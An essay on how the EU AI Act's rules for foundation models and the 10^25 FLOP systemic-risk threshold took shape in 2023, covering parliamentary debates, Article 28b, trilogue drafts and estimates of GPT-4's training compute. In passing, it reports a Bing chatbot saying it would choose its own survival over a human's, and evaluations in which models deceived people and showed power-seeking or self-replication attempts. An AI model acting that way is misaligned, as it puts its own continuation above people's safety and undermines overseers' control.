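Milan Uhrík, a Slovak member without a group, may have described GPT-4 without naming it. He spoke of a student who asked a Microsoft chatbot whether it would choose its own survival or a human's, and the chatbot said it would choose its own. The story matches an exchange with Microsoft's Bing chatbot that a student in Munich had published in February 2023. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, as Microsoft confirmed in March. If Uhrík meant this exchange, it is the closest that either debate came to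 evidence of GPT-4's behaviour. However, it was one user's conversation, so it doesn't show how often the model would answer that way.

Three people mentioned extinction or an existential threat in June, and their purposes differed:

- Brando Benifei, the S&D co-rapporteur, brought up warnings of human extinction in order to set them aside. Benifei told the plenary that Parliament had worked on a response to risks that already existed, as opposed to futuristic ones.
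- Alexandra Geese (Greens/EFA) cited a 2022 survey in which, as Geese put it, half of AI researchers saw a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction. Geese asked who would board a plane with such odds of crashing.
- Barry Andrews (Renew) quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on the existential threat from AI, but concluded that the law should focus on the intended use of the technology, not on the technology itself.

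Only Geese used the danger of extinction to argue for rules on models like ChatGPT, citing a survey of opinions from before ChatGPT's release. Geese then gave a much more immediate example, floods of disinformation and deepfakes. Two other members, Elżbieta Kruk (ECR) and Francesca Donato (no group), warned that people might lose control of AI, and both cited an open letter signed by AI experts.

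In July, speakers focused on more ordinary harms, especially the use of artists' and writers' work as training data. In a speech about data protection and copyright, Emmanuel Maurel (The Left) remarked in passing that people must be able to unplug AI mechanically in case it one day had the idea of taking control.

Several MEPs drew on their own use of AI. Damian Boeselager (Greens/EFA) had built a simple chatbot with code that ChatGPT wrote. Dita Charanzová (Renew) warned that ChatGPT gave false answers with false footnotes. This is the same problem as OpenAI's "subtly false" text, but anyone who used ChatGPT in 2023 could have noticed it. Vitanov read out a passage on the risks of generative AI, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Edina Tóth (no group) had done something similar in June with a rhyming speech, and later cited it as proof of how far AI had come, according to Hungarian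 Conservative's *European Parliament Votes on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

Seán Kelly (EPP) came closest to citing research by OpenAI. He mentioned a recent paper predicting that AI could affect at least half the tasks of around 20% of US workers. The figures fit a March 2023 study by researchers from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, which estimated the share at 19%. That estimate was based on human and GPT-4 ratings of which job tasks a language model could speed up, not on observations of people at work.

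Three MEPs who explained why Parliament had written the new rules referred to a product that millions of people were using, and none mentioned a test of a model. Co-rapporteur Dragoş Tudorache said in June that generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm", and that leaders and policymakers had needed "a small demonstration provided by a powerful chatbot" to see what was coming. Benifei, the other co-rapporteur, described the chapter on "systems like ChatGPT" as a way to achieve transparency and to reduce discrimination and illegal content. Laurence Farreng (Renew) told the plenary that MEPs had reworked the text in response to generative AI.

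Just before the vote on 14 June, Tudorache said that 300 media outlets had covered the committee vote and that 99.6% of their reports were positive, according to the European Parliament's *Akt o umělé inteligenci* (2023).

Some speakers thought alarm was playing too large a part. Svenja Hahn (Renew) recalled in July that, as ChatGPT grew, people had quickly called for strict rules or even a ban because nobody knew exactly what it could do. Charanzová urged members to act on facts, not emotions. Commission vice-president Věra Jourová, who had opened the July debate with ChatGPT's user numbers and an OECD report on bias and disinformation, closed it by asking members "not to legislate out of hysteria" but to use "good evidence" and "solid analysis".

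MEPs did not cite tests of GPT-4 when they argued for the text in public, though they may have discussed such tests in the closed meetings where they negotiated it. Plenary speeches last a few minutes at most and are meant for the public as much as for other members.

### What Article 28b required

Article 28b set out the duties of any provider of a foundation model. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, called it perhaps the most significant change from the drafts of the Commission and the Council. Paragraph 2 has seven duties for all foundation models, and paragraph 4 adds three for those used in generative AI:

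| Clause | What the provider had to do | Role of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Identify and reduce the risks it could reasonably foresee to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, to the environment, and to democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained | Show this through "appropriate design, testing and analysis" |
| 2(b) | Use only data under suitable governance, with checks on sources and bias | None for the model's behaviour |
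| 2(c) | Achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity | Assess these by methods such as model evaluation and extensive testing |
| 2(d) | Reduce energy use and waste, following technical standards | Measure energy and resource use |
| 2(e) | Write technical documentation and instructions for companies that build on the model | None |
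| 2(f) | Set up a quality management system | None |
| 2(g) | Register the model in an EU database | Publish test results in the entry |
| 4(a) | Make sure people know that they are dealing with an AI system | None |
| 4(b) | Build in safeguards against generating illegal content | None specified |
| 4(c) | Publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training | None |

Clauses 2(a) and 2(c) contain most of the testing requirements Parliament wanted. In 2(c), "interpretability" means how well people can understand why a model produces its answers, and "corrigibility", a term from AI safety research, means how readily people can correct the model. Both clauses mention independent experts, but only as an example of a suitable method, so a provider could have relied on its own staff if it could show that their methods were appropriate.

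Article 28b also set no minimum result for tests, which were part of a provider's evidence that it had managed its risks. A provider had to reach "appropriate" levels of safety and predictability, taking into account the state of the art and measurement guidance that public bodies had yet to write. The article did not list abilities that a model must not have, such as giving useful help with a weapon, or impose extra duties on providers whose models did badly in a test.

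The database entry would have required providers to describe the model's capabilities and limitations, its performance on benchmarks, the results of internal and external testing, and the computing power used to train it. For GPT-4, OpenAI had published some information on the first three but had refused to disclose the computing power.

Parliament justified these duties in recital 60g by citing the complexity and unexpected impact of foundation models, and the weak position of companies that build on a model without any control over its development. The duties were meant to share responsibility fairly between these companies and the model's developers. The academics in Madiega's briefing reasoned similarly, and the argument would apply even to a model that had passed every safety test.

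Recital 60h is the best evidence that developers' own testing influenced Parliament. It says that experts in checking products against legal requirements lacked experience with foundation models and that methods for outside audits were still under development. It adds that the AI industry was meanwhile developing substitutes, including model evaluation and red teaming. It then recommends extensive testing of models, for example with independent evaluators.

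OpenAI's work on GPT-4 fits this description well, since the company had outside experts red-team the model and a separate organisation evaluate it. But the recital does not name OpenAI or GPT-4, and other companies were using the same methods. Anthropic, for example, had published a detailed account of its red teaming in 2022. Parliament evidently used the industry's practice as a template. Its drafters may have taken the GPT-4 system card as their example, but we can't tell from the wording. The recital also does not rely on anything the testers found.

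In plenary, MEPs repeatedly asked for labels on AI-generated content, safeguards against illegal content and openness about copyrighted training data, which are the subjects of the extra duties for generative AI in clauses 4(a) to 4(c). Hardly anyone mentioned the testing duties. Vitanov came closest in July, when he listed the duties to identify foreseeable risks and to develop ways of reducing them.

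All of the duties in paragraph 2 applied to every foundation model, regardless of how capable it was or whether the provider released it as a paid service, inside a product or under a free and open-source licence. Recital 60g excluded simpler models that people could not adapt to a wide range of tasks, but this exclusion depended on how general a model was rather than how capable it was. The provider of a mediocre model that could write, translate and summarise would still have had the same duties as the provider of GPT-4.

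Parliament's text made one distinction based on scale. It defined "large training runs" as those that need computing resources above a very high threshold, but gave no figure. A new EU body, the AI Office, was to suggest the threshold and keep track of such runs. A provider that crossed the threshold would have had no additional duties under Article 28b.

MEPs presented this uniform approach as moderate. Hahn said in June that they had chosen quality standards for general-purpose and generative AI rather than bans or a high-risk classification. Tom Vandenkendelaere (EPP) described an intermediate category with additional transparency duties. In July, Benifei called the result "a light but targeted legislative intervention". No one in either debate mentioned the later idea of stricter duties for only the most capable models.

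### Stanford's grading of ten providers

On 15 June 2023, the day after Parliament's vote, Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, which estimated how far existing models met the requirements in Parliament's text. They found 22 requirements for foundation models and selected the 12 that outsiders could assess from public information.

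For each of the 12, they wrote a scale from 0 to 4 and graded one leading model from each of ten providers, so the highest possible total was 48:

| Provider | Model | Score out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face and BigScience | BLOOM | 36 |
| EleutherAI | GPT-NeoX | 29 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | 27 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 25 |
| Cohere | Command | 23 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion v2 | 22 |
| Meta | LLaMA | 21 |
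| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 8 |
| Anthropic | Claude | 7 |
| Aleph Alpha | Luminous | 5 |

GPT-4's score reflects what OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI received full marks for describing the model's capabilities and limitations and for reporting evaluations, but no points for disclosing copyrighted training data, computation or energy use. Openness about internal and external testing was rare across all ten providers, which together earned 10 of a possible 40 points for it.

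The top two places went to BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, which a broad community of researchers had developed in the open. BLOOM came from an international collaboration that documented almost everything it did, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), came from a non-profit group. Both were much less capable than GPT-4. Anthropic came second to last because it had published very little about Claude, and its score is not evidence that Claude was more dangerous than BLOOM.

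The researchers could hardly have measured danger with this method, because they graded public documents and did not test the models. On risks, a provider earned points for describing its model's risks and the steps it had taken against them. A model could therefore have scored anywhere from 0 to 48 depending on its documentation, whether it was dangerous or harmless. Parliament's requirements, which the researchers were grading against, had much the same limitation. They asked every provider for evidence about its model but did not specify which findings would make a model too dangerous to release.

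## Why negotiators singled out the most capable models

Article 28b gave every provider of a foundation model the same basic duties. By October 2023, negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission were instead discussing stricter duties for a few of the most capable models. One reason was to spare small developers. The other, which the Spanish presidency put in writing, was that the next models might have abilities nobody yet understood. The presidency said nobody had the tools to measure such abilities, so it proposed to identify the most capable models by the amount of computation used to train them.

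### Who first proposed a stricter tier

People outside the negotiations suggested a separate group of models soon after Parliament's vote in June. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Brussels economic policy think tank Bruegel, recommended lighter duties for models that were not systemically important. It argued that large firms can better afford compliance and that a mistake by a small firm with few customers does less damage. Both reasons concern the size of the company rather than how a model behaves in a test.

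Kai Zenner, a European Parliament staffer writing in a personal capacity, made a more detailed proposal in *A law for foundation models*, the essay on the OECD's site. Zenner wanted the Commission to designate "systemic foundation models", much as it designates very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act once they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The possible criteria included the money invested in a model, the computation used to train it, the number of tasks it could do without extra training, and how many people downloaded or used it. Bruegel cited Zenner's essay before the essay was published and thanked Zenner for feedback, so the two proposals were not independent.

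Zenner, who was close to the negotiations, knew of tests like the Alignment Research Center's. In a passage of the essay on why some experts feared AI, Zenner wrote that they pointed to model evaluations in which some models were beginning to deceive people and showed signs of seeking power. But Zenner argued for a stricter tier on grounds of competition. If every developer had to comply with Article 28b, Zenner argued, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would find it easiest and would extend their lead. Zenner also thought that international cooperation would be a better answer than the AI Act to the danger of an uncontrollable AI.

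In the trilogues, the Commission seems to have raised the idea first. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) relays a report by the French news service Contexte on the session of 2 and 3 October. The Commission suggested orally that all foundation models should follow good practices such as documentation and testing, and that those with a significant impact should also face evaluations or outside audits. One anonymous source said the dividing line was not yet clear, and another said size could be a criterion. The Commission planned to present the option to the member states on 6 October.

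Open Future, a group that campaigns for open access to digital resources, saw a resemblance to its own July policy paper. The Commission may have drawn on that paper or on Zenner's essay, but it had also drafted the Digital Services Act, so it hardly needed outsiders to suggest the pattern. Later that month, Gulf News reported that negotiators from all three institutions supported extra rules for the largest models. Its unnamed sources said the aim was to address concerns about powerful models such as GPT-4 without overburdening start-ups.

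### The three tiers of 17 October

The earliest detailed version is in an annex to the presidency's note of 17 October, the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). The Commission's two tiers had become three:

| Tier | What it covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks | Document the model, its training and the results of internal red teaming; evaluate it on standard benchmarks; give information to companies that build on it and let them test it |
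| "Very capable" foundation models | Models above a compute threshold, with exceptions | The duties above, plus red teaming by outside testers, a system for assessing and reducing risks, and regular checks by independent auditors |
| General-purpose AI systems "at scale" | Systems with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users (both figures provisional) | Red teaming by outside testers and a system for assessing and reducing risks |

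Much of this came from EU law on online platforms. The two user thresholds match the numbers in the Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on companies that control access to large digital markets. The presidency wanted the new AI Office to approve the outside testers, and cited the "trusted flaggers" of the Digital Services Act as its model. Platforms must give priority to these organisations' reports of illegal content.

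The presidency defined very capable foundation models as those with abilities that went "beyond the current state-of-the-art" and that people might not yet fully understand. GPT-4 was the state of the art in October 2023, so on a literal reading the tier was for its successors. That reading fits the presidency's plan to set the threshold to match expectations for the best models of 2024 and 2025, so that the tier would capture the most advanced models when the law took effect.

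A test of GPT-4 could not show what those later models would do. A series of tests on successive models could at most suggest a trend, and the presidency did not cite one. It named no model or test result in its argument for the tiers. The systemic risks it had in mind were large-scale danger to life or public health, and harm to democracy from mass disinformation.

The presidency could have taken the phrase "emergent capabilities" in its note from many sources. OpenAI's system card has a section on "risky emergent behaviors", but researchers had used "emergent" for unexpected abilities in large models well before GPT-4, and Bruegel used the presidency's exact phrase about foundation models in general.

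### Computation in place of tests

The presidency's case for a compute threshold had several steps:

1. Some models may have capabilities that nobody fully understands, and these deserve closer attention because of possible systemic risk.
2. Tools to predict and measure those capabilities do not yet exist.
3. Researchers have found substitutes, such as the amount of computation used in training.
4. The law should therefore presume that a model above a set amount is very capable, and its provider should have to notify the AI Office.
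5. The provider may try to show that the model is not very capable after all. The AI Office may also exceptionally place a model below the threshold in the tier, for instance after scientists have raised concerns.
6. Once better tools exist, the Commission can adjust the threshold.

The presidency acknowledged that the research behind the substitute was very recent, covered only large language models and depended on several factors. It suggested also measuring the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications built on a model.

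The presidency came closest to discussing test results when it claimed that no suitable tools existed, although developers and academics were already running many tests. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) lists several public rankings of language models and describes HELM, a Stanford project that scores models on accuracy, calibration (how well their confidence matches their accuracy), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 for self-replication. But none of these tests gave regulators an agreed score above which a model needed stricter rules. Kutterer also notes that HELM had shown how much such comparisons cost and how hard it was to access the necessary data.

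Prediction was even harder, because the presidency wanted a threshold for models that companies had not yet released and in some cases had not yet trained. Computation suits that purpose because developers can estimate it in advance. Outsiders can estimate it too, from the speed of the chips, the length of the training run and the share of their top speed that the chips reach in practice. *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, by the global catastrophic risk research group ORCG, puts that share at 30% to 40% in most cases.

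The presidency therefore had a practical problem that GPT-4's test results did not solve. The lack of an accepted test of dangerous capabilities in 2023 influenced the tier. If such a test had existed, the negotiators might well have written it into the law.

### Google's case for performance tests

Google opposed the plan in an October 2023 paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. The paper uses the presidency's names for the tiers, so Google was probably responding to the note or an earlier draft. Google wanted the law to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses, with a separate code of practice for the most advanced models. Most of the paper, however, is about how to identify those models if the law had to single them out.

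Google's main objection was that the amount of computation used to train a model does not indicate how risky it is. It gave the example of two models trained with the same number of operations. The first developer checks the training data for bias and errors, tests the model continuously and keeps evaluating it after release, while the second does little of this. Both models would fall on the same side of any compute threshold, even though the first would be much safer.

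Google also did not think computation was a reliable guide to ability. It accepted that larger models tended to be more capable, but only if the model's design, training method and data stayed the same, and developers keep changing all three. Google pointed to LLaMA and Mistral 7B, which performed surprisingly well for their size, and to small models that learn from the outputs of larger ones. A threshold could therefore miss a less powerful but unsafe model. Some of these examples concern size rather than computation, and a small model trained on a lot of data can use as much computation as a larger one. But as training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with less computation, so Kutterer expected any fixed threshold to become less useful over time.

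Google also objected to the user thresholds, because a company learns how many users a model has only after release, and because that number is a poor measure of the harm they might do. Millions of people might use one model for trivial tasks, while a few officials in a critical sector could cause great damage with another. People with bad intentions would look for a harmful tool whether or not it was popular.

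Google wanted to judge models by their outputs rather than by a count of operations, and compared this to crash-testing cars instead of inspecting how they are made. Unlike a count of operations, a performance test can reflect the safeguards a developer has added. Under Google's proposal, the Act would have stated the aim of addressing new risks from new capabilities. It would have left voluntary codes or similar forums to settle which tests to use, which models to cover and what providers should do about the risks.

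But Google also conceded that benchmarks and evaluations were "still very nascent" and that any threshold based on them would need constant revision. It admitted that capability is not the same as risk, because a weaker model can do more harm than a stronger one if someone uses it in a sensitive area or removes its safety filters. This is a problem for tiers based on either performance or computation.

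The comparison with cars has another weakness. Crash tests are informative because every car goes through the same procedure, and someone other than the manufacturer runs or supervises it. Google opposed a general requirement for outside red teaming, arguing that the field had no settled standards and too few qualified testers, and that such testing risked exposing trade secrets. These concerns were reasonable in 2023, but they also mean that no equivalent of a crash test existed, which was the presidency's reason for using computation.

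The presidency did not publish a reply to Google, but it addressed most of Google's argument in its note. Like Google, it wanted to measure capabilities directly, and it saw the threshold as something to revise once that became possible. Until then, Google wanted voluntary codes, while the presidency wanted a numerical threshold that would make the law apply to the next generation of models from the start.

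Google's example of the two models is also a weaker objection than it first appears, because the threshold determined which providers had to test their models and manage the risks. It was not meant to certify that a model was safe or dangerous. Those duties would change the practices of the careless developer in the example most. If the tier had been based on test results, someone would have had to test a model before knowing whether the law required the stricter tests.

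Google had a stronger argument about small models with dangerous abilities. The presidency answered that the AI Office could add a model that fell below the threshold, but this works only if someone notices the danger and reports it.

European companies also criticised the threshold. On the day of the fourth trilogue, the European AI Forum, an association of AI companies, published *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) with Aleph Alpha and two other firms. They argued that a fixed number would need constant updating and would be easy to get round. They also claimed that computation did not correlate with capabilities at all, and indicated only that a model might be large. This claim went further than Google's, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's success in predicting GPT-4's performance on programming problems from much smaller models.

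The European AI Forum's alternative was to sort models by openness rather than by performance tests. A provider that published its model, documents on the model's risks and a guide to responsible use would have had no duties beyond those for all foundation models. Providers of closed models would have faced outside red teaming and independent audits. The developer of a model with dangerous abilities could therefore have avoided the stricter duties by releasing it openly.

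### The November drafts and the breakdown

The tiered approach gained support at the trilogue of 24 October. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) reports that Parliament gave up its plan to treat all foundation models alike. On 5 November the presidency presented draft rules under which all providers would document what their models could and could not do. Providers of the most powerful models, now called "high-impact" foundation models, would also register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. A further proposal on 7 November dealt with enforcement. *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), by the law firm Akin, reports that the Commission would have had sole power to investigate breaches of certain duties and could have demanded access to a model.

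The negotiators still had to agree on how to recognise a high-impact model. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted them in the Act itself because the decision was so important. On 8 November the co-rapporteurs, Tudorache and Benifei, proposed four, which DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) lists:

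- the amount of training data
- the number of parameters
- the computing resources
- performance on benchmarks

Only the last of these criteria concerns what a model can do, and it was the least ready to use, since the presidency had just written that the necessary tools did not exist. The co-rapporteurs wanted the Commission to develop a method for assessing models against the thresholds and to adjust those thresholds as technology changed. A developer can count the other three, although OpenAI had published none of them for GPT-4.

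Negotiators probably chose computation partly because Parliament insisted on having the criteria in the Act. The Council's plan would have given the Commission up to 18 months after the law took effect to find better tests. Criteria in the Act had to be ready by December, so they could use only what people could already measure.

The talks then broke down over whether to regulate foundation models at all. DLA Piper dates the breakdown to 10 November, when larger member states tried to withdraw the tiered approach. Kohn and van Neerven date it to 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party. They write that governments objected to any rules for foundation models and that Parliament's representatives left two hours early. Parliament has no seat in that working party, so this account probably combines two meetings, one among the governments and a later one with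 Parliament.

France, Germany and Italy led the opposition, partly under pressure from national AI companies, as Kohn and van Neerven reported. In a joint paper, they called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in place of "untested norms", and argued that the law should cover applications of AI rather than the technology itself. They also wanted no EU sanctions at first, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The three governments rejected binding rules for the models regardless of how lawmakers chose which ones to regulate, so better tests would not have met their objection.

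### How the tier became "systemic risk"

On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that kept the tier but replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". The stricter duties now applied to models with systemic risk, which the Commission proposed to identify at first by computation. To win over the three governments, it added codes of practice and model cards, which are short documents describing a model and its limits. Negotiators discussed the text on 21 November without agreeing on it, but it became the basis for further talks. Three days later, MEPs accepted codes in a working document, provided that they supplemented binding transparency duties for all models.

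The presidency's next draft, in the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (28 November 2023), merged October's three tiers into two. Widely used products no longer had their own tier. A model could enter the stricter tier through high-impact capabilities, through its reach in the EU market, or by a decision of the AI Office. The draft presumed that a model had sufficient reach if it had 10,000 registered business users. It also dropped outside red teaming from the provider's duties.

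A small change in the definition meant that GPT-4 and the other leading models of the day could qualify for the tier, along with their successors. In October the tier was for capabilities beyond the state of the art, but the new draft covered those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. On paper, the draft relied mainly on technical tools, including benchmarks, to evaluate whether a model had high-impact capabilities, and computation only created a presumption that it did. But there were no agreed tools yet, so the presumption was the only part that anyone could apply immediately.

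The draft defined high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities, without identifying any capability that made a model dangerous. Kutterer calls the definitions tautological and expects them to encourage providers to contest their classification. The draft also described a model with systemic risk as one whose outputs "may not be known and understood" when its developer releases it, which made ignorance about a model part of the reason for regulating it. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, similarly criticizes the adopted law, arguing that its concept of systemic risk builds uncertainty into the rules without resolving it.

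Kutterer uses the GPT-4 system card to work out which risks might be specific to advanced models, but finds it of limited help. Most of the risks OpenAI listed had already appeared in smaller models. The main new risk came from connecting GPT-4 to other systems, as in the tester's search for chemicals, while self-replication remained hypothetical. On this reading, the card gave the negotiators good reasons to worry about language models in general, but fewer reasons to single out the most capable ones. Kutterer wrote after the deal, though, and does not claim that the negotiators used the card this way.

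On 1 December, late in the negotiations, Stanford CRFM (2023), the centre that had graded the ten providers in June, proposed basing the tier of stricter duties on a model's demonstrated impact on society instead. Possible measures included the number of paying customers, applications built on the model, and questions people sent to it. The researchers wanted the AI Office to set the threshold later, because so much about foundation models was still uncertain. Under this proposal, the law would have relied on evidence of a model's use rather than its abilities, and regulators could have collected that evidence only after release.

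The negotiators kept computation as the main trigger. The draft of 28 November set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the December deal lowered it to 10^25.

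## How the compute threshold was set at 10^25

The compute threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP between the draft of 28 November 2023 and the text of 6 December, the day the final trilogue began. GPT-4's training compute was almost certainly below 10^26 FLOP and probably above 10^25. Neither text names a model or gives a reason for its figure, so the case that GPT-4 influenced the threshold depends on outside estimates, the Commission's later statements, and the other changes negotiators made at the same time.

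### How to estimate training computation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers estimate the computation in a training run with a simple rule:

C = 6ND

C is the number of floating-point operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters to reduce the error takes about four more. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, but it is usually accurate enough to estimate a model's training compute to the right power of ten.

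OpenAI disclosed in 2020 that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule therefore gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The Act's threshold is roughly 32 times as high.

A developer can spend the same computation on a large model that reads little text or on a small one that reads a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that about 20 tokens per parameter gave the best results for a fixed amount of computation. With that ratio, D equals 20N, so C equals 120N², and the size of the model follows from the computation:

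| Training computation | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 billion | 580 billion |
| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion |
| 10^26 FLOP | 910 billion | 18 trillion |

Ten times the computation therefore buys a model with only about three times as many parameters.

Developers often use far more text than this, because a small model is cheaper to run after training. The European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and describes it as typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the same rule, that model would be trained on about 17 trillion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter.

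Some models, called "mixtures of experts", use only part of their network for each token. For these models, N is the number of parameters used per token, which can be a small fraction of the total.

### Estimates of GPT-4's computation

OpenAI published neither N nor D for GPT-4. The most detailed outside account, published by the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis in July 2023, relied on unnamed sources. It described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters, about 280 billion of them active for each token, trained on about 13 trillion tokens. On these figures, the rule gives 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

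Training compute can also be calculated from SemiAnalysis's description of the hardware. The newsletter reported that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each chip can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, and the newsletter reported that the chips reached 32% to 36% of that speed in practice. Multiplying the middle values gives 2.2 × 10^25 operations again. This shows that the newsletter's figures are consistent with each other, but it doesn't independently confirm them.

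Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models' computation, estimated that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Its 90% confidence interval ran from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, and it cautioned that it had much less information about GPT-4 than about most models in its database. The bottom of that range is just under the Act's threshold of 10^25. If the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was about a one in ten chance that GPT-4 fell below the threshold and a negligible chance that it exceeded 10^26.

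These estimates were good enough for choosing between powers of ten, but a finer threshold, such as 1.5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^25, would have seriously risked putting GPT-4 on the wrong side of it.

### From 10^26 to 10^25

The higher number already had a precedent in an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share their red-teaming results. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) points out that the EU's stricter tier overlaps with these reporting rules. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

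The presidency's draft came four weeks after the order and used the same threshold, 10^26. The presidency may have copied the American figure, but the part of the draft on thresholds does not mention the order. The figure also fitted the presidency's October plan to target the best models of 2024 and 2025.

The table compares some well-known models of late 2023 with the two drafts and with 10^24, a lower number that one legal scholar proposed after the deal. The figures for GPT-3, BLOOM, Llama 2, PaLM and Falcon are based on what their developers disclosed. The PaLM 2 figure is based on a CNBC report on internal Google documents. The rest are Epoch AI's estimates.

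| Model | Estimated training computation | Above 10^24? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | No | No | No |
| BLOOM | 4 × 10^23 | No | No | No |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 8 × 10^23 | No | No | No |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.6 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Falcon 180B | 4 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| PaLM 2 | 7 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
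| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably | No |
| Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably | No |

The presumption in the November draft would not have applied to any of these models, but the one in the December text probably applied to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which Google announced on 6 December and released two months later.

But the Council of the EU's November draft also had a threshold of 10,000 registered business users. OpenAI had announced in early November that two million developers worldwide were building on its models. GPT-4 would therefore very likely have qualified for the tier based on its number of business users. GPT-3.5, which was cheaper and less capable but also very popular, might have qualified too.

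The December text, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, omits that second threshold. The drafters evidently removed it in a hurry, because a later clause still refers to "points a) and b)" of the old list. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), citing the news site Euractiv, says the number of business users became one of the criteria in a new annex for designating models case by case.

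Dropping the user threshold narrowed the tier, since a popular but modest model no longer entered automatically, while lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 widened it. If the drafters had dropped the user threshold and kept 10^26, no model on the market would have entered the tier automatically when the law was agreed. The lower compute threshold kept GPT-4 in the tier, which is probably the best explanation for the change, though no document confirms that the drafters reasoned this way.

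The November definition of high-impact capabilities also suggests a threshold below 10^26. GPT-4 was generally regarded as the most advanced model available in late 2023, so a presumption starting at 10^26 would have excluded the model that best fitted the definition.

It is not publicly known who asked for the lower number. The December text is headed as a revision of the second version of a "Commission compromise proposal", so the Commission was drafting in the days between the two texts. It could have chosen 10^25 itself or written down a demand from Parliament, which had wanted duties for every foundation model and had good reason to prefer a lower threshold. Kutterer credits both the Commission and the Spanish presidency with guiding the agreement but does not say where the number came from. Euractiv reported that the negotiators provisionally agreed on the threshold in the first part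 of the final trilogue.

In December the drafters also changed what counts towards the total by adding the word "cumulative". A recital in the adopted law explains that the total includes compute used before release for activities such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The formula C = 6ND covers only the main training run, so it can understate the legal total.

None of these changes required a test of GPT-4. Its training computation would have been the same if the outside experts had found it harmless or if it had managed to replicate itself. Its rank among existing models did matter, and people could see that rank from exam scores and benchmarks. Published results on general ability may therefore have helped to set the threshold, but results on dangerous abilities had no obvious role.

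### The Commission's explanation

At a press briefing on 11 December, three days after the deal, Commission officials said they had chosen the criterion to include important generative AI models, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*. They did not say whether any existing model met it. One official said that companies were "best placed to make this assessment" and that the rules "were not written with certain companies in mind".

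The answer was procedurally correct. Under the Act, providers must notify the Commission when a model passes the threshold, and only OpenAI and its close partners knew how much computation GPT-4 had used. But the answer was hard to reconcile with the first explanation, since officials could hardly have known that the threshold would cover the important models without some idea of how much computation those models had used.

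In a set of questions and answers from the same month, the Commission wrote more openly that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, namely GPT-4 and probably Gemini. It added that people did not yet understand the capabilities of such models well enough, and called the FLOP count a first proxy for capability. This is the clearest official link between GPT-4 and the threshold, although it dates from after the deal. The Commission cited GPT-4 as an example of a frontier model with uncertain abilities, and did not refer to any testers' findings.

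*Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023), drawing on outside estimates, also reported on 9 December that experts thought GPT-4 was the only model that would automatically qualify. The article mistakenly gives the threshold in operations per second.

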